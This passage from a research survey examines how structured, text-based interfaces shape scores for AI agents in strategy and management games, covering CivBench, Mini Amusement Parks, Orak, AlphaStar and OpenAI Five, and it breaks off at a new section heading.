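It is unclear whether the models really held these beliefs. Sobotka and colleagues define a belief as the most accurate estimate that a linear formula can extract from the model's activity, and they don't assume that the model uses it. A formula given only the game's payoffs and past moves estimated the opponent's habits almost as well as the internal probe did, since the answer is close to a simple count. The internal result alone is therefore weak evidence that the model had worked anything out. But the same gap appeared when the researchers used the models' own stated estimates, and that result is harder to dismiss.

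Other results complicate the idea that the models form good beliefs but fail to act on them. Writing the internal estimate into the prompt reduced the bias towards A but didn't reliably raise payoffs. The probes were least accurate in a version where the models had to infer the opponent's type from two possible payoff tables, yet Llama chose the best reply 94% of the time in that version. It seems to have found good actions without identifying the type.

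Newer models do better. GPT-5.4 mini nearly closed the gap in games with two actions, where acting on its stated belief would have raised its expected payoff in only 8.5% of trials, compared with 28.1% in games with three actions. The bias towards particular letters mostly disappeared in GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which reasoned in writing before answering.

An agent that orders a granary through a function call has to take the same steps as a player in these games: assess the situation, work out the best action, and write down that action's name. The last step can go wrong for reasons unrelated to the merits of the action. A model that tends to pick the option labelled A makes much the same kind of mistake as one that clicks on the neighbouring button, since a different labelling or layout would change what it does. Execution can therefore still fail when an agent chooses a structured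 action, even though the code behind the action works perfectly.

A defender can object that strategic competence by definition includes turning beliefs into good actions. This objection is fair when applied to comparing expected payoffs, but not to the preference between letters. Either way, a low score doesn't show whether the agent misjudged its opponent or judged correctly and then chose badly. *STOCKTAKE* (2026) proposes to separate these by comparing the agent with an ideal statistical reasoner that sees only what the agent sees. If the agent were instead compared with a player that knows the hidden facts, a low score could reflect missing information as well as a failure to act on what it knew.

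### Strategy that comes with the interface

The third premise can fail in subtle ways. In chess, beginners often forget en passant, a rare pawn capture, and a player who works from the board may never consider it. An interface that lists every legal move will include en passant whenever it is available, so the player no longer has to think of it, though they still have to pick the best move.

A list of allowed actions could make a large difference. In the puzzles of Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues, agents that acted one step at a time ended about two thirds of the solvable tasks by attempting an action the rules didn't allow in the current state. These attempts accounted for 84% of the failures. A list would have prevented all of these attempts, although some of the agents would then have failed in other ways. Sobotka and colleagues' poker prompt contains such a list ("Your legal actions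 are: check, bet").

Advice in the prompt can also supply strategy. He and colleagues give every model a five-step routine to repeat each turn, warn it that some clients are unreliable, and name the command that reveals which ones. They also recommend running several tasks at once when possible. They say Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a gap between reasoning and execution, because it wrote itself a rule to do one task at a time and then accepted four on the next turn. It averaged about seven tasks at once and went bankrupt in two of three runs, while Claude Opus 4.6, which made the most money, averaged two. But Sonnet's rule contradicted the prompt, which remained in view on every turn. Sonnet may have failed to follow its own plan or followed the designers' advice too far.

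Artiles and colleagues avoided this problem by giving the rules without strategic hints, and then measured how much hints would help. Haiku had lost all ten of its tournament games against Claude Sonnet 5. A stronger model studied Haiku's practice games and wrote it a handbook of up to eight tips, including a specific opening plan. Haiku won 11 of 20 games against Sonnet 5 with the final version, but none with a handbook the stronger model wrote from the rules alone. Some of the useful tips were about issuing valid orders, so the gain wasn't purely strategic. Haiku also never beat Claude Opus 5 set to high reasoning, which countered the opening in a way Haiku couldn't answer. Still, a designer who put such a handbook in the standard prompt would be crediting the model with a plan it hadn't devised.

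The actions can contain strategy too. Consider this imaginary series:

```
attack(unit=7, target=12)
capture_city(city=5)
conquer(player=2)
win_game()
```

All four are structured actions, but the code behind `capture_city` must choose which units to send and when, and the code behind `win_game()` must make every decision. An agent with `win_game()` could score 100% with no strategic competence, because a sufficiently abstract action handles the strategic decisions as well as the clicking.

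One test of whether a structured action leaves the strategy to the agent is whether two good players could disagree about how to carry it out. With `set_city_production`, only the clicking remains once they have chosen the city and the building. But they could easily disagree about how to carry out `capture_city`, so the programmer who wrote it has made strategic choices for the agent. OpenAI Five, a system that played *Dota 2*, also relied on scripts for some choices.

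### Two structured interfaces, two scores

An interface can affect how well an agent plans even if it gives no advice and makes no choices for the agent. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues gave the same models the same puzzles in two forms. In the offline form, the model read a description and wrote a complete plan. In the online form, it used tool calls to inspect the puzzle and take one action at a time. Both forms had the same actions and rules, and neither involved a screen.

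GPT-4o solved 57.5% of the solvable puzzles offline with a plain prompt, and 77.5% when the prompt first asked it to reason step by step. Online, it solved at most 40%. All four models did worse online, although the online form was no harder in principle, because an agent could fetch the full description with four calls, write a complete plan, and then carry it out. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues think the agents probably did worse because they committed to single actions before they had a whole plan. The agents also rarely checked their beliefs against the current state, doing so before only 7.3% of their actions.

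These were older models without built-in reasoning, and the online rules were strict, with a single disallowed action ending the attempt. The difference could be much smaller for current models. But two structured interfaces to the same puzzles gave very different scores, which is a problem for the fourth premise. Writing a plan in advance and planning while acting may be different skills, and "strategic competence" could refer to either.

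*SAGA* (2026) reports a related result from a strategy game about building cities. Its system lets models request information when they need it, while other systems send the full state every time. It also changes how the agents divide up decisions and learn from earlier games. It beat each of the two strongest rival systems in at least 72% of direct comparisons. The paper concludes that raw reasoning is less of a bottleneck than the way a system organises observations, decisions and feedback. If so, a poor score with structured actions may be partly due to how the designers laid out the information.

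### Isolation as a matter of degree

Defenders of structured tests can accept most of this and reply that partial isolation can still be useful. Games dominated by failed orders were very rare for 17 of the 18 models in the TextCraft tournament. The models that took the quiz could also read the positions. So most of the difference between a model with 96 wins and one with 45 probably comes from how well they play.

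The second part of the reply is that testing one component is legitimate if the researchers report it as such. *GroundAct* (2025), which tests whether agents can tell which actions are possible in a described environment, states that its text format isolates reasoning from perception. It then lists what the format leaves out, including continuous movement, physical feedback and time pressure, and adds that the findings need checking on real robots. Artiles and colleagues similarly state that their ranking applies to each model together with its harness, and that a different layout could change the order.

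This reply only covers claims about performance within the test. "The model chose well among these 15 commands, with this prompt and no time limit" is a different claim from "the model is a good strategist". To judge how much the claims differ, a reader needs to know what the code decided, what the prompt advised and how often orders failed. He et al. list several simplifications of their startup simulation, such as a fixed staff, but don't include the prompt's advice in that list. But they print the whole prompt in an appendix, so readers can judge its influence.

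## Strategy and management games played through structured actions

Several research groups have built strategy and management games in which agents act only through structured actions or text commands. The agents can't misclick, and the game usually waits while they think. They still lose most games of *Civilization VI*, run theme parks far less profitably than skilled people do, and leave many of their own plans unfinished. Game logs record what an agent asked for and what it ordered, which gives some idea of where its play went wrong.

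### Civilization VI as text

CivBench, the source of the `set_city_production` example, covers nearly all of *Civilization VI* with 76 tools. Of these, 27 look up the game's state, and most of the others move units, manage cities, conduct diplomacy, or set research and government policy. For each lookup, fixed code reads the game's internal data and formats it as text. No second language model summarises the data, so the same query in the same position always returns the same text.

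The text includes some judgments as well as facts. It marks a neighbour's army as "MUCH STRONGER", suggests sites for new cities, and estimates the damage an attack will do. When a model checks its progress towards victory, it also receives a rule-based assessment of which routes are still viable. Andrews and colleagues also gave every model a playbook of more than 200 lines, which they had refined over ten games. It recommends spending any gold above 500 that has no planned use, having four or five cities by turn 100, and checking on rivals every 20 turns. The interface therefore supplies some strategy, and a good result would partly reflect the playbook.

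Four models played 23 complete games against the computer opponents built into *Civilization VI* and won only three. Claude Opus 4.6 won two of its eight games, Gemini 3.1 Pro won one of six, GPT-5.4 won none of eight, and Kimi-K2.5 lost the only game it played. These differences between models could easily be due to chance. A larger sample would be expensive, because each game costs between $31 and $229 in API fees and takes two to eight hours. All three wins were science victories, which require a long research programme followed by a series of space projects.

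It is also hard to say how poor three wins in 23 games is, because Andrews and colleagues didn't run a simple scripted player through the same tools for comparison. They also didn't test whether a different text format would have changed how the agents played. They treat the games as a pilot study and focus on two habits they found in every model with enough data to measure.

### What agents don't ask about

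A person playing *Civilization VI* sees the minimap and the rivals' scores without asking, while an agent in CivBench has to query such information, which takes time and fills up part of the model's context. Andrews and colleagues call this difference the *sensorium effect*. A human player also has to open a panel to see how close each rival is to winning, but the agent has to remember to ask about nearly everything. The models' playbook included the warning "You only know what you explicitly query."

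To measure how much agents kept watch, the researchers calculated a *proactive monitoring rate*:

monitoring rate = strategic monitoring calls / all calls except infrastructure calls

Strategic monitoring calls include `get_victory_progress` and `get_diplomacy`. Infrastructure calls, such as `end_turn`, only keep the game running. Each model's average rate was between 0.96% and 2.13%.

These low percentages don't by themselves show that an agent ignored the playbook. The playbook recommends three monitoring queries every 20 turns, or 45 in a 300-turn game. A full game takes thousands of calls. If it took 4,000, an agent that followed the schedule perfectly would use only about 1.1% of its calls for those queries.

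Comparing the agents' checks with the playbook's schedule gives better evidence. Under the playbook, agents were supposed to check every player's progress towards victory every 20 turns, but they checked only once every 30 to 75 turns. They also didn't check more often late in the game, when a rival is most likely to be close to winning.

In all 20 defeats, this query would have revealed the threat from a rival at least 20 turns before the game ended. In eight of them, the agent never made the query during the last 20 turns. These eight are clear failures to look, however well the code would have presented the answer, but they don't show that looking would have saved the game. In the other 12, the agent did make the query during the last 20 turns and still lost.

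The agents followed other parts of the playbook more closely. The three models that played several games averaged between 4.0 and 4.7 cities by turn 100, in line with the target of four or five. This may be because the game overview always includes the agent's number of cities, while checking a rival's progress towards victory requires a separate query. If so, putting the victory standings in the overview might remove much of the problem. Andrews and colleagues suggest scheduled queries and automatic warnings, but haven't tested either.

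A structured interface makes this kind of neglect easy to detect, because the log shows that the agent never requested the information. With screenshots, a rival's score could be visible on every turn, and the log wouldn't show whether the agent had noticed it.

### Plans that agents don't carry out

The second habit concerns what agents do with their own plans. At the end of each turn, an agent in CivBench writes a diary entry, which includes concrete actions for the next five to ten turns. Andrews and colleagues took 142 commitments from these entries and checked whether the agent had carried out each one within ten turns:

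follow-through = (Y + 0.5 × P) / N

Y is the number of commitments the agent carried out fully, P is the number it carried out partly, and N is the total. The researchers call this measure RAG@10, short for *reflection-action gap*, although a higher score means a smaller gap.

| Model | Wins | Defeats without a victory check in the last 20 turns | Follow-through within ten turns |
|---|---|---|---|
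| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2 of 8 | 3 of 6 | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 63.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 of 6 | 1 of 5 | 65.8% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 | not measured |

Some of the missing actions were just late. Across the three models, the score was 40.8% after five turns, 57.7% after ten and 63.4% after twenty. After twenty turns, the agents had still done nothing about 27.5% of their commitments.

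A low score can also reflect good judgment. An agent that planned to found a city and then saw an enemy army on the site would be right to change its mind, but doing so would lower its score. Claude had the lowest follow-through and the most wins, which fits this explanation, but there were so few games that this may be chance. The commitments were also not a random sample. Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled them, and a researcher who independently labelled 100 of them agreed with it on 92%.

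Changing circumstances can't explain every unfulfilled commitment, however. One agent failed to carry out "Check victory progress", which takes a single call that an enemy can't block.

### Building on a map without seeing it

Construction games add the difficulty of arranging things in space. *Mini Amusement Parks (MAPs)* (Aroca-Ouellette, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulation in which the player runs a theme park on a grid of 20 by 20 tiles. Each morning the player takes one action, such as building a ride, hiring a mechanic or changing a price, and then the guests spend the day in the park. An easy game lasts 50 days, while a medium game lasts 100 and requires the player to research better rides, shops and staff before using them.

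People play through a graphical interface. Agents get the same information as JSON text, along with the game's manual, and reply with an action written like a Python function call. An order for a carousel might look like this (the argument names are illustrative):

```
place(type="ride", subtype="carousel", x=4, y=7)
```

The score is the final value of the park as a percentage of the value that people achieved on the same map. GPT-5 did best of the five models. After 100 days of practice on other maps, it reached 15.5% on easy and 10.2% on medium. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues therefore report that humans outperform AI systems by 6.5 times on easy and 9.8 times on medium. Without the practice, GPT-5 reached 13.9% and 7.2%, so people scored about 7 times and 14 times as high.

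The human scores come from a public online leaderboard, where players could attempt the same map repeatedly and share strategies. The agents could not retry the maps used for scoring. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues therefore treat the human scores as an upper bound, and the 6.5-fold advantage doesn't show how a person would compare with GPT-5 on a first attempt. All five models date from 2025.

The medium game lasts 100 days instead of the easy game's 50, which gives a park more time to grow. On one of the three test maps, the human result rose from about 761,000 on easy to 4.3 million on medium. GPT-5's average fell from about 154,000 to 79,000, probably because the medium game penalizes a player who doesn't plan research in advance. The other models handled research particularly badly. In 13 of the 14 games in which one of them researched an expensive type of roller coaster, it never built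 one.

To find out how much of the difficulty was spatial, the researchers let a simple program choose where each building went, while the model still decided what to build. The program looked for empty tiles near the entrance and existing buildings, put rides beside water where possible, and put certain shops beside busy paths.

| Model (easy games) | Model chooses the location | Program chooses the location |
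|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 13.9% | 21.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.5% | 8.4% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.4% | 1.0% |

All three models did better with the program, though scores varied so much between games that the exact gains are uncertain. A few lines of code could choose locations better than GPT-5 did. Even with this help, GPT-5 earned only about a fifth as much as the human players, so poor placement can't fully explain the gap. The models also built too few shops and didn't vary what they built enough. Claude and Gemini chose to do nothing on more than 40% of their turns, often while saving up for a single purchase, whereas the best human players almost never waited.

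Spatial problems were even more prominent in *We Put Claude Code in RollerCoaster Tycoon*, which describes an informal experiment by the financial software company Ramp. Ramp's staff wrote a command-line program, `rctctl`, that lets Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, look up park data and issue orders by typing. Instead of the game's picture of the park, the agent can request a grid of letters, with P for a footpath, R for a ride's track and T for a tree.

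The agent was good at everything that didn't depend on the map. It wrote useful reports on finances and guest complaints, set prices, ran marketing campaigns, and hired staff, whom the game places automatically. It reliably placed drinks stalls. It succeeded about 80% of the time with simple rides such as a carousel, which also need an entrance, an exit and a path. It did badly with large roller coasters. It often gave up on finding a good site, put the coaster on empty land far from the main paths, and then failed to build a path to it, leaving an expensive ride that no guest could reach.

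Ramp blames the "awkward spatial interface" for these failures. This is plausible, since the agent did worse on tasks that depended more on the map, but nobody gave the same agent a picture of the park for comparison. The staff also used AI to write nearly all of the software and admit that it's hard to tell which parts work. Still, the experiment illustrates a risk for any test that replaces a screen with text. The agent no longer has to find buttons, but it has to reconstruct the park's layout from rows of letters, which may be harder than looking at it. A bad park could then result from the text format as much as from bad planning.

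*Factorio*, a game about building automated factories, also mixes planning and layout. The Decoder's *Factorio joins growing list of video games doubling as AI benchmarking tools* reports on the Factorio Learning Environment, in which a model writes Python code to place machines, connect them and read their status. The code replaces placing and connecting each machine by mouse. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best of six models, completed 15 of 24 set tasks, and none of the others completed more than 10. The six models are now old, and none was a reasoning model.

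The models failed in three ways. They arranged and connected machines inefficiently, favoured short-term goals, and got stuck in repetitive attempts to fix faults. Only the focus on short-term goals is plainly a matter of strategy. The repetitive fixes come partly from the interface, since an agent that acts by writing programs also has to debug them. Strategy still made a difference. In a mode where the only task was to build the largest possible factory, Claude invested early in electric drills, which greatly increased its iron output, while other models kept making basic products.

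### Games reduced to a few choices

Some designers have removed far more of the original controls. *Orak* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) adapts 12 popular video games for language models. One of them is *Her Story*, a point-and-click mystery in which the player searches a police database of 271 interview clips. To search on screen, the player clicks the search bar, types a keyword and presses Enter. Playing a clip takes four more steps, including closing it afterwards. Orak replaces these seven steps with two actions, searching for a keyword and playing a clip from the results.

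Players are scored by the share of clips they watch. GPT-5 reached 74.9%, slightly above the 72.6% average of three human novices. The weaker models' failures had nothing to do with clicking. GPT-4o-mini reached only 21.2% because it kept searching for words it had already tried, such as "alibi" and "evidence", although the prompt contained its search history and told it not to repeat keywords. Small open models searched for whole phrases, which rarely match a transcript, or found new clips and didn't play them. The score measures how thoroughly a player explores the archive, but not whether the player worked out what happened.

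In Orak's version of *Super Mario*, Mario runs to the right by himself, the game pauses while the model thinks, and the model only chooses how high to jump. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model, scored 38 out of 100 for distance, while human novices scored 100. Park and colleagues found that most models misjudged the arc of Mario's jump while he was in the air, so he hit obstacles or ran into monsters. The model doesn't press buttons, but it still has to judge the timing and height of each jump from a list of coordinates, which isn't strategy in the ordinary sense.

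Business simulations come closer to isolating strategic choice. Allen and McDonald (2026), in *How Well Can AI Do Strategy?*, tested models on Back Bay Battery, a simulation that business schools use for teaching. The player manages a battery company for eight years. Most of its revenue comes from an established technology whose sales will fall around the fourth year. A newer technology could eventually replace it, but only after several years of research spending that at first earns nothing.

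Each year, Allen and McDonald's program gave the model all the information a human player could look up, and the model replied with 14 numbers for prices, sales forecasts and research budgets. If the numbers broke a rule, the model could try again up to three times. It didn't have to search for information, navigate menus or place anything on a map. Allen and McDonald also changed the names of the company and its products so that a model couldn't recall published advice on how to win.

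Scores rose with newer models, then fell. OpenAI's o3-mini had the highest score, and several other models from late 2024 and early 2025 also beat the average of 249 MBA students. GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were stronger on most other tests, scored below the students' average. These three models earned high profits from the old technology but invested too little in the new one. In one run, GPT-5's stated plan was to "pause all" research on the newer technology because of its "long lead times".

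This could reflect a difference in aims rather than ability. The score gives equal weight to total profit, total revenue, and final-year revenue from the new technology, but the prompt didn't specify which of these mattered. A model that tried to maximise profit would score badly even if it did so skilfully. Allen and McDonald tested this by telling the models to focus on the new technology. GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro improved only slightly, which suggests that misunderstanding the goal wasn't their main problem. With the same instruction, o3-mini did much worse because it neglected the old business and ran up losses until the simulation dismissed it as manager.

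The models' results are only loosely comparable with the students', because the students played at home through the ordinary interface and were taking a course on exactly this kind of dilemma. The models can be compared with each other more reliably, since they all received the same information in the same form. Monitoring, layout and invalid orders are unlikely to explain a poor result here, so the models most likely made poor choices about investment.

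### Valid actions and missed opportunities

In a full management game, an agent can also fail by doing too little. In *FromPitch2Board*, Zang (2026) tested this by giving agents three jobs of increasing scope in the same simulated football league. The coach picks the team and its tactics, the recruiter also buys players, and the manager does all of this, sells players, and is responsible for the budgets. The agents worked entirely through a text interface.

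GPT-5.6 averaged 46.1 league points per season as coach and 58.1 as recruiter, but only 46.8 as manager. The additional duties erased nearly all of what it had gained from buying players. Judging by the logs, this may be because it acted less often. It passed on 1.1% of its opportunities to act when it was recruiter and 57.9% when it was manager. Some of this increase could be harmless, since a manager receives offers for players that are often best ignored. But its bids for new players also fell from 5.9 per season to 1.3, even though other clubs were no less likely to accept them. It spent less money as manager, yet the club's overall value didn't improve.

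Zang also ran a simple rule-based manager in the same league, which gives a reference point that CivBench lacks. GPT-5.6 did clearly better than the rules when it was coach, but only about as well as them when it was manager. The other three models, tested in the same way, kept or increased their advantage over the rules when they became managers, so the passivity isn't a general feature of language models. It may not even be a fixed feature of GPT-5.6, because Zang tested that model only in a harness that kept no memory between decisions, and two other models did better as managers in harnesses that managed their own context.

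GPT-5.6 issued no invalid actions as recruiter or manager. The problem was the orders it didn't give, so a test that checked only for failed orders would have missed it. The same is true of the *Civilization* agents that never checked whether a rival was about to win, and of the park managers that researched a roller coaster and never built it. These failures happened without a screen to control, so missed clicks can't explain them, and the logs made it possible to count how often an agent failed to look or to act.

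## Interfaces that give an agent more than a human player has

Taking away the screen spares an agent some work, but it can also give the agent abilities that no human player has. The interface may supply exact numbers, show the whole map at once, let the agent hit every target, and accept orders faster than a person can type them. Researchers faced this problem before language models could play complex games. In 2018 and 2019, DeepMind and OpenAI built systems that beat professionals at *StarCraft II* and *Dota 2*. Both were neural networks that acted through structured interfaces. They improved through reinforcement learning, playing huge numbers of games and adjusting towards whatever earned rewards such as winning.

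### Two ways to command an army

In 2017, DeepMind and Blizzard, the developer of *StarCraft II*, released a set of research tools for the game. Vinyals, Ewalds and colleagues (2017), in their paper *StarCraft II*, describe the main one, a Python package called PySC2. Each action in PySC2 is a function name followed by arguments. Selecting a group of units and sending it somewhere takes two actions (the coordinates are illustrative):

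```
select_rect(select_add=0, (20, 31), (27, 38))
move_screen(queued=0, (50, 12))
```

In PySC2, an agent moves units with two actions. The first draws a box around the units, and the second sends them to a point on the screen. PySC2 has about 300 such functions, with 13 types of argument. They are closer to clicks than to the structured actions they resemble, because their arguments are mostly screen positions. PySC2 mainly saves the agent some key presses. To send the units, a person would press M, perhaps hold shift, and then click.

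Vinyals and colleagues deliberately kept the agents' actions close to a human player's. Blizzard had designed StarCraft II for a mouse and keyboard, and the researchers thought the game was more interesting because players must divide their effort between strategy, the economy and the army. Other research tools let a program command every unit separately, which can take more actions per minute than any person could manage. The PySC2 agents acted about 180 times a minute. People make between 30 and 300 actions a minute, and professionals often exceed 500 in bursts.

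DeepMind's later system, AlphaStar, used what DeepMind calls the *raw interface*. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, list six parts of an AlphaStar action:

| Part | What it specifies |
|---|---|
| Action type | What to do, such as move a unit or train a new one |
| Selected units | Which of the agent's units should do it |
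| Target | A unit, or a point on a 256 by 256 grid covering the map |
| Queued | Whether to do it now or after earlier orders |
| Repeat | Whether to issue the order several times |
| Delay | How long to wait before observing the game again |

Together these allow about 10²⁶ different actions at each step. The second part gives the agent an ability that people lack. A person who draws a box with the mouse selects all of their units inside it, so pulling three wounded soldiers out of a crowd takes several careful clicks. AlphaStar can name the three soldiers and move them with one action. The delay, by contrast, limits the agent. *AlphaStar Unplugged* (2023), a later paper on training such agents from recorded games, explains that an agent could in theory act at every game step, but that this would be unfair to people, who can't.

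### The dispute over AlphaStar's matches

In December 2018, AlphaStar played five games against each of two professionals, Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, and won all ten. TLO did not play the race (faction) he uses professionally. DeepMind announced the results the next month in *AlphaStar* (2019) and acknowledged that the raw interface had given the system a wider view. AlphaStar could read the details of every visible unit on the map at once, though areas it hadn't scouted stayed hidden. A human player sees only one part of the map in detail and must keep deciding where to point the camera.

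DeepMind also reported that AlphaStar averaged about 280 actions a minute, compared with 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO, and took 350 milliseconds on average to react, so it seemed to have won despite being slower. Five days later, DeepMind clarified that TLO's rapid-fire keys had inflated his count and that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than either player's.

Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, used replays to examine what the players' actions were for. In the second game between AlphaStar and MaNa, MaNa peaked at 615 actions a minute over five seconds and AlphaStar at 495. But MaNa reached his peak early in the game by switching rapidly between groups of units without giving them orders, while AlphaStar reached its peak in battle, with precisely timed commands. In 15 games between human professionals, Korzekwa found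 no clear case of anyone exceeding about 450 useful actions a minute in combat. AlphaStar came close to 500 or exceeded it in every win over MaNa. Korzekwa concluded that AlphaStar had probably won through speed, but that this was harder to prove than many critics assumed.

In its defence, DeepMind trained two new agents, one with the raw interface and one with a *camera interface*. The camera agent had to move a camera, saw only what was on the screen, and could choose locations only within that view. After seven days of training, both had passed 7,000 on DeepMind's internal version of the rating scale for online players, well above its estimates for TLO and MaNa. The camera agent was almost as strong as the raw-interface agent. DeepMind concluded that AlphaStar had won through better decisions rather than its click rate, its reactions or the raw interface.

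The experiment supports only part of that conclusion. It varied the camera, so it provides little evidence about click rate or reaction time. The ratings also came from an internal league of AlphaStar agents, and an agent that competes well against the others may still have weaknesses that a person would exploit. MaNa beat a prototype of the camera version in a live game, but this is only weak evidence against the conclusion, because it was a single game and the prototype had trained for half as long as the league that produced his earlier opponents.

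DeepMind and its critics also disagreed about whether *micro*, the control of individual units, counted as strategy or execution. DeepMind credited AlphaStar's "macro and micro-strategic decision-making", while critics saw superhuman micro as the unfair advantage. Rock Paper Shotgun's *Google DeepMind AI beats StarCraft 2 pros 10-1* argued that this advantage undermined the idea that AlphaStar had out-thought its opponents. The article also quoted the AI researcher Vanessa Volz, who pointed out that some of AlphaStar's strategies were unfamiliar to the professionals and may have won by surprise.

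### Limits on sight and speed

For the version of AlphaStar in the 2019 *Nature* paper, DeepMind worked out new limits with professional players and Blizzard. The agent now had to use a camera and could make at most 22 non-duplicate actions in any five seconds. It took about 110 milliseconds to process what it saw and act. It also chose in advance when to look again, on average 370 milliseconds later, so it could be late to notice unexpected events. Under these conditions it ranked above 99.8% of rated human players. Playing as the Protoss race, it averaged 187 effective actions a minute, slightly more than its human opponents' 165, but it peaked at 587, compared with 1,814 for the humans.

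Vinyals and colleagues also tested how the limits affected performance, using agents that had only learned to imitate human players. Against the game's built-in "elite" opponent, these agents won 96% of games without the camera restriction and 87% with it, so the restriction roughly tripled their losses. This effect is larger than the January comparison suggested, though reinforcement learning might have closed some of the gap.

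The results for speed were stranger. In a shortened training run, the researchers varied the limit on actions and rated the resulting agents on the Elo scale, where a higher number means a stronger player:

| Limit on actions, relative to the normal one | Rating |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1,145 |
| 25% | 1,419 |
| 50% | 1,536 |
| 100% | 1,540 |
| 200% | 1,411 |
| No limit | 1,392 |

Halving the limit made almost no difference, and removing it made the agent worse. Vinyals and colleagues suggest that the faster agents spent their training perfecting unit control instead of learning varied strategies. TLO, who advised DeepMind and is a co-author of the paper, said in Rock Paper Shotgun's *We spoke to Google about their AI that can play at StarCraft* that before the limits, AlphaStar often favoured a single type of unit and won with one perfectly executed attack, and that its strategies became more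 diverse afterwards. An interface can therefore change which strategies an agent learns as well as how well it carries them out. But the ratings came from games against other AlphaStar agents, so they don't show that the unlimited version would have been easier for a person to beat.

The limits also changed what worked against AlphaStar. Human players often attack in two places at once, because the opponent can look at only one. After the December matches, MaNa said he had realised how much his play relied on forcing mistakes. TLO found that the camera version, like a person, sometimes missed something when he did several things at once.

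AlphaStar could still select any set of its units anywhere on the map, and its interface listed details that people have to remember or infer, such as how soon an enemy unit could fire again. But it aimed less accurately within the camera's view than people do. TLO judged the games fair, and Vinyals and colleagues write that AlphaStar didn't seem to exploit its extra abilities, though they acknowledge that there is no universally accepted definition of fairness for such matches.

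### OpenAI Five's numbers and scripts

In *Dota 2*, two teams of five players, each controlling one hero, try to destroy each other's main building. OpenAI Five beat the reigning world champions, Team OG, 2–0 in April 2019. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes an interface that replaced the screen with about 16,000 numbers. For each visible unit, these included its position, recent health, attack damage, and the time until an approaching projectile would hit it.

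Berner and colleagues took care to include only information that a human player could also get, but OpenAI Five received all of it at every step, while a person has to click around the map and through menus to find it. They used numbers instead of screen images partly because they wanted to study strategic planning rather than vision, and partly because drawing every frame would have multiplied the computing power needed for training. They didn't believe the difference significantly biased the comparison with people, but they didn't measure its effect. They also observed that OpenAI Five was unusually good at choosing when to risk an attack with a badly wounded hero. Exact health figures and arrival times may explain some of that skill, and a person who had them might take the same risks.

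An action consisted of a primary action, such as moving, attacking or casting a spell, and up to three parameters: the target unit, an offset from a unit, chosen from a 9 by 9 grid, and a delay of up to three frames. To cast a spell on an area near an enemy, the system specified the spell, the enemy and the offset, so it couldn't miss because of a slip of the mouse. Simple filters also removed many unavailable actions, such as spells that were still recharging, before the system chose.

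OpenAI Five observed the game every fourth frame, or 7.5 times a second, and its chosen action took effect one observation later. Its reaction time was between 5 and 8 frames, or 167 to 267 milliseconds, with an average of 217. Human visual reactions take about 250 milliseconds in laboratory studies. The system's reactions never slowed when the game became hectic, and Berner and colleagues note that people probably take longer in a real game, so its advantage was likely larger than these averages suggest.

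The neural network didn't make every decision. Hand-written scripts handled four of them:

- which of a hero's abilities to improve, and in what order
- which items to buy
- which items to keep ready for use and which to store
- how to control the courier, a unit that delivers items from the shop

The first two are strategic, since the right purchase, for example, may depend on what the enemy is doing. OpenAI Five followed a fixed list for each hero. Berner and colleagues call these lists "carefully crafted" and expected teams with random items to do worse. In their acknowledgements, they thank a writer of *Dota 2* guides for "guides and builds". The knowledge of what to buy therefore came from people, through the designers. This contradicts the third premise of the isolation argument, that the interface supplies no strategy.

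The scripts didn't necessarily make OpenAI Five stronger. Berner and colleagues believed that it could eventually have done better without them, since a fixed list can't adapt to an opponent. Their experience with *buyback*, which lets a player pay to revive a dead hero immediately, shows why they kept some scripts. When they first let the network make this decision, it did worse than the script, and they had to introduce the change gradually. By the time of the match against OG, the network controlled buyback, but scripts still handled the shopping. The victory shows what the network and the scripts could do together, but not how well the network would have chosen items.

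### Human scores from a different interface

TLO, MaNa and the members of OG all played with a screen, a mouse and a keyboard. Comparing their results with those of a system using a structured interface combines two differences. If A is an agent's score and H is a person's:

A(structured) − H(screen) = [A(structured) − H(structured)] + [H(structured) − H(screen)]

The first bracket compares the agent with a person who has the same information and actions. The second measures how much the structured interface helps that person. Suppose a person scores 60 with the screen and would score 80 with the structured interface, while the agent scores 70. The agent appears to be 10 points better than the person, but it would be 10 points worse if both used the structured interface. A human score recorded through the ordinary screen therefore can't serve as a baseline for an agent that uses the structured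 interface.

Tests of language models have the same problem, although the models' advantages differ from AlphaStar's. Language models are too slow to outpace a person in a game that keeps running, but a harness that pauses the game gives them unlimited time to choose each action, which a person playing normally doesn't have. They may also receive exact values and complete lists that a person would have to look up or estimate.

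The second bracket can also be negative. In Mini Amusement Parks, people saw the park and models read JSON text. A person given only the text might do much worse, in which case the reported human lead over GPT-5 partly reflects the better interface. But having exact figures in a convenient form might instead help a person, which would make the lead even larger.

Having people use the agent's interface would help to settle this. Vinyals and colleagues did so informally in 2017, to check that the PySC2 interface didn't severely handicap their agents. They played *StarCraft II* from the simplified maps that PySC2 shows an agent, each of which displays one property such as unit type or health. They found that a person could still select and control even small units at a resolution of 64 by 64 or higher, but they didn't report a human score that could serve as a baseline.

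## Games and visual tasks run through both kinds of interface

TLO and MaNa used a different interface from AlphaStar when they lost to it, so nobody could tell how much of the result came from the players rather than the interfaces. Testing one agent with both interfaces avoids this problem. A *matched comparison* keeps the goals, starting states and success checks the same and changes only the interface. The *interface gap* is the agent's score with raw GUI control minus its score with structured actions, so a negative gap means the agent did better with structured actions.

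Two comparisons from 2026, one on browser games and one on visual tasks, found gaps of four points or less between the two kinds of interface. In other experiments, researchers kept the actions the same and changed what the agent saw, or whether the game paused while the agent chose its next action. Those changes often made a much larger difference than the choice of interface did in the two comparisons.

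### Browser games with two sets of controls

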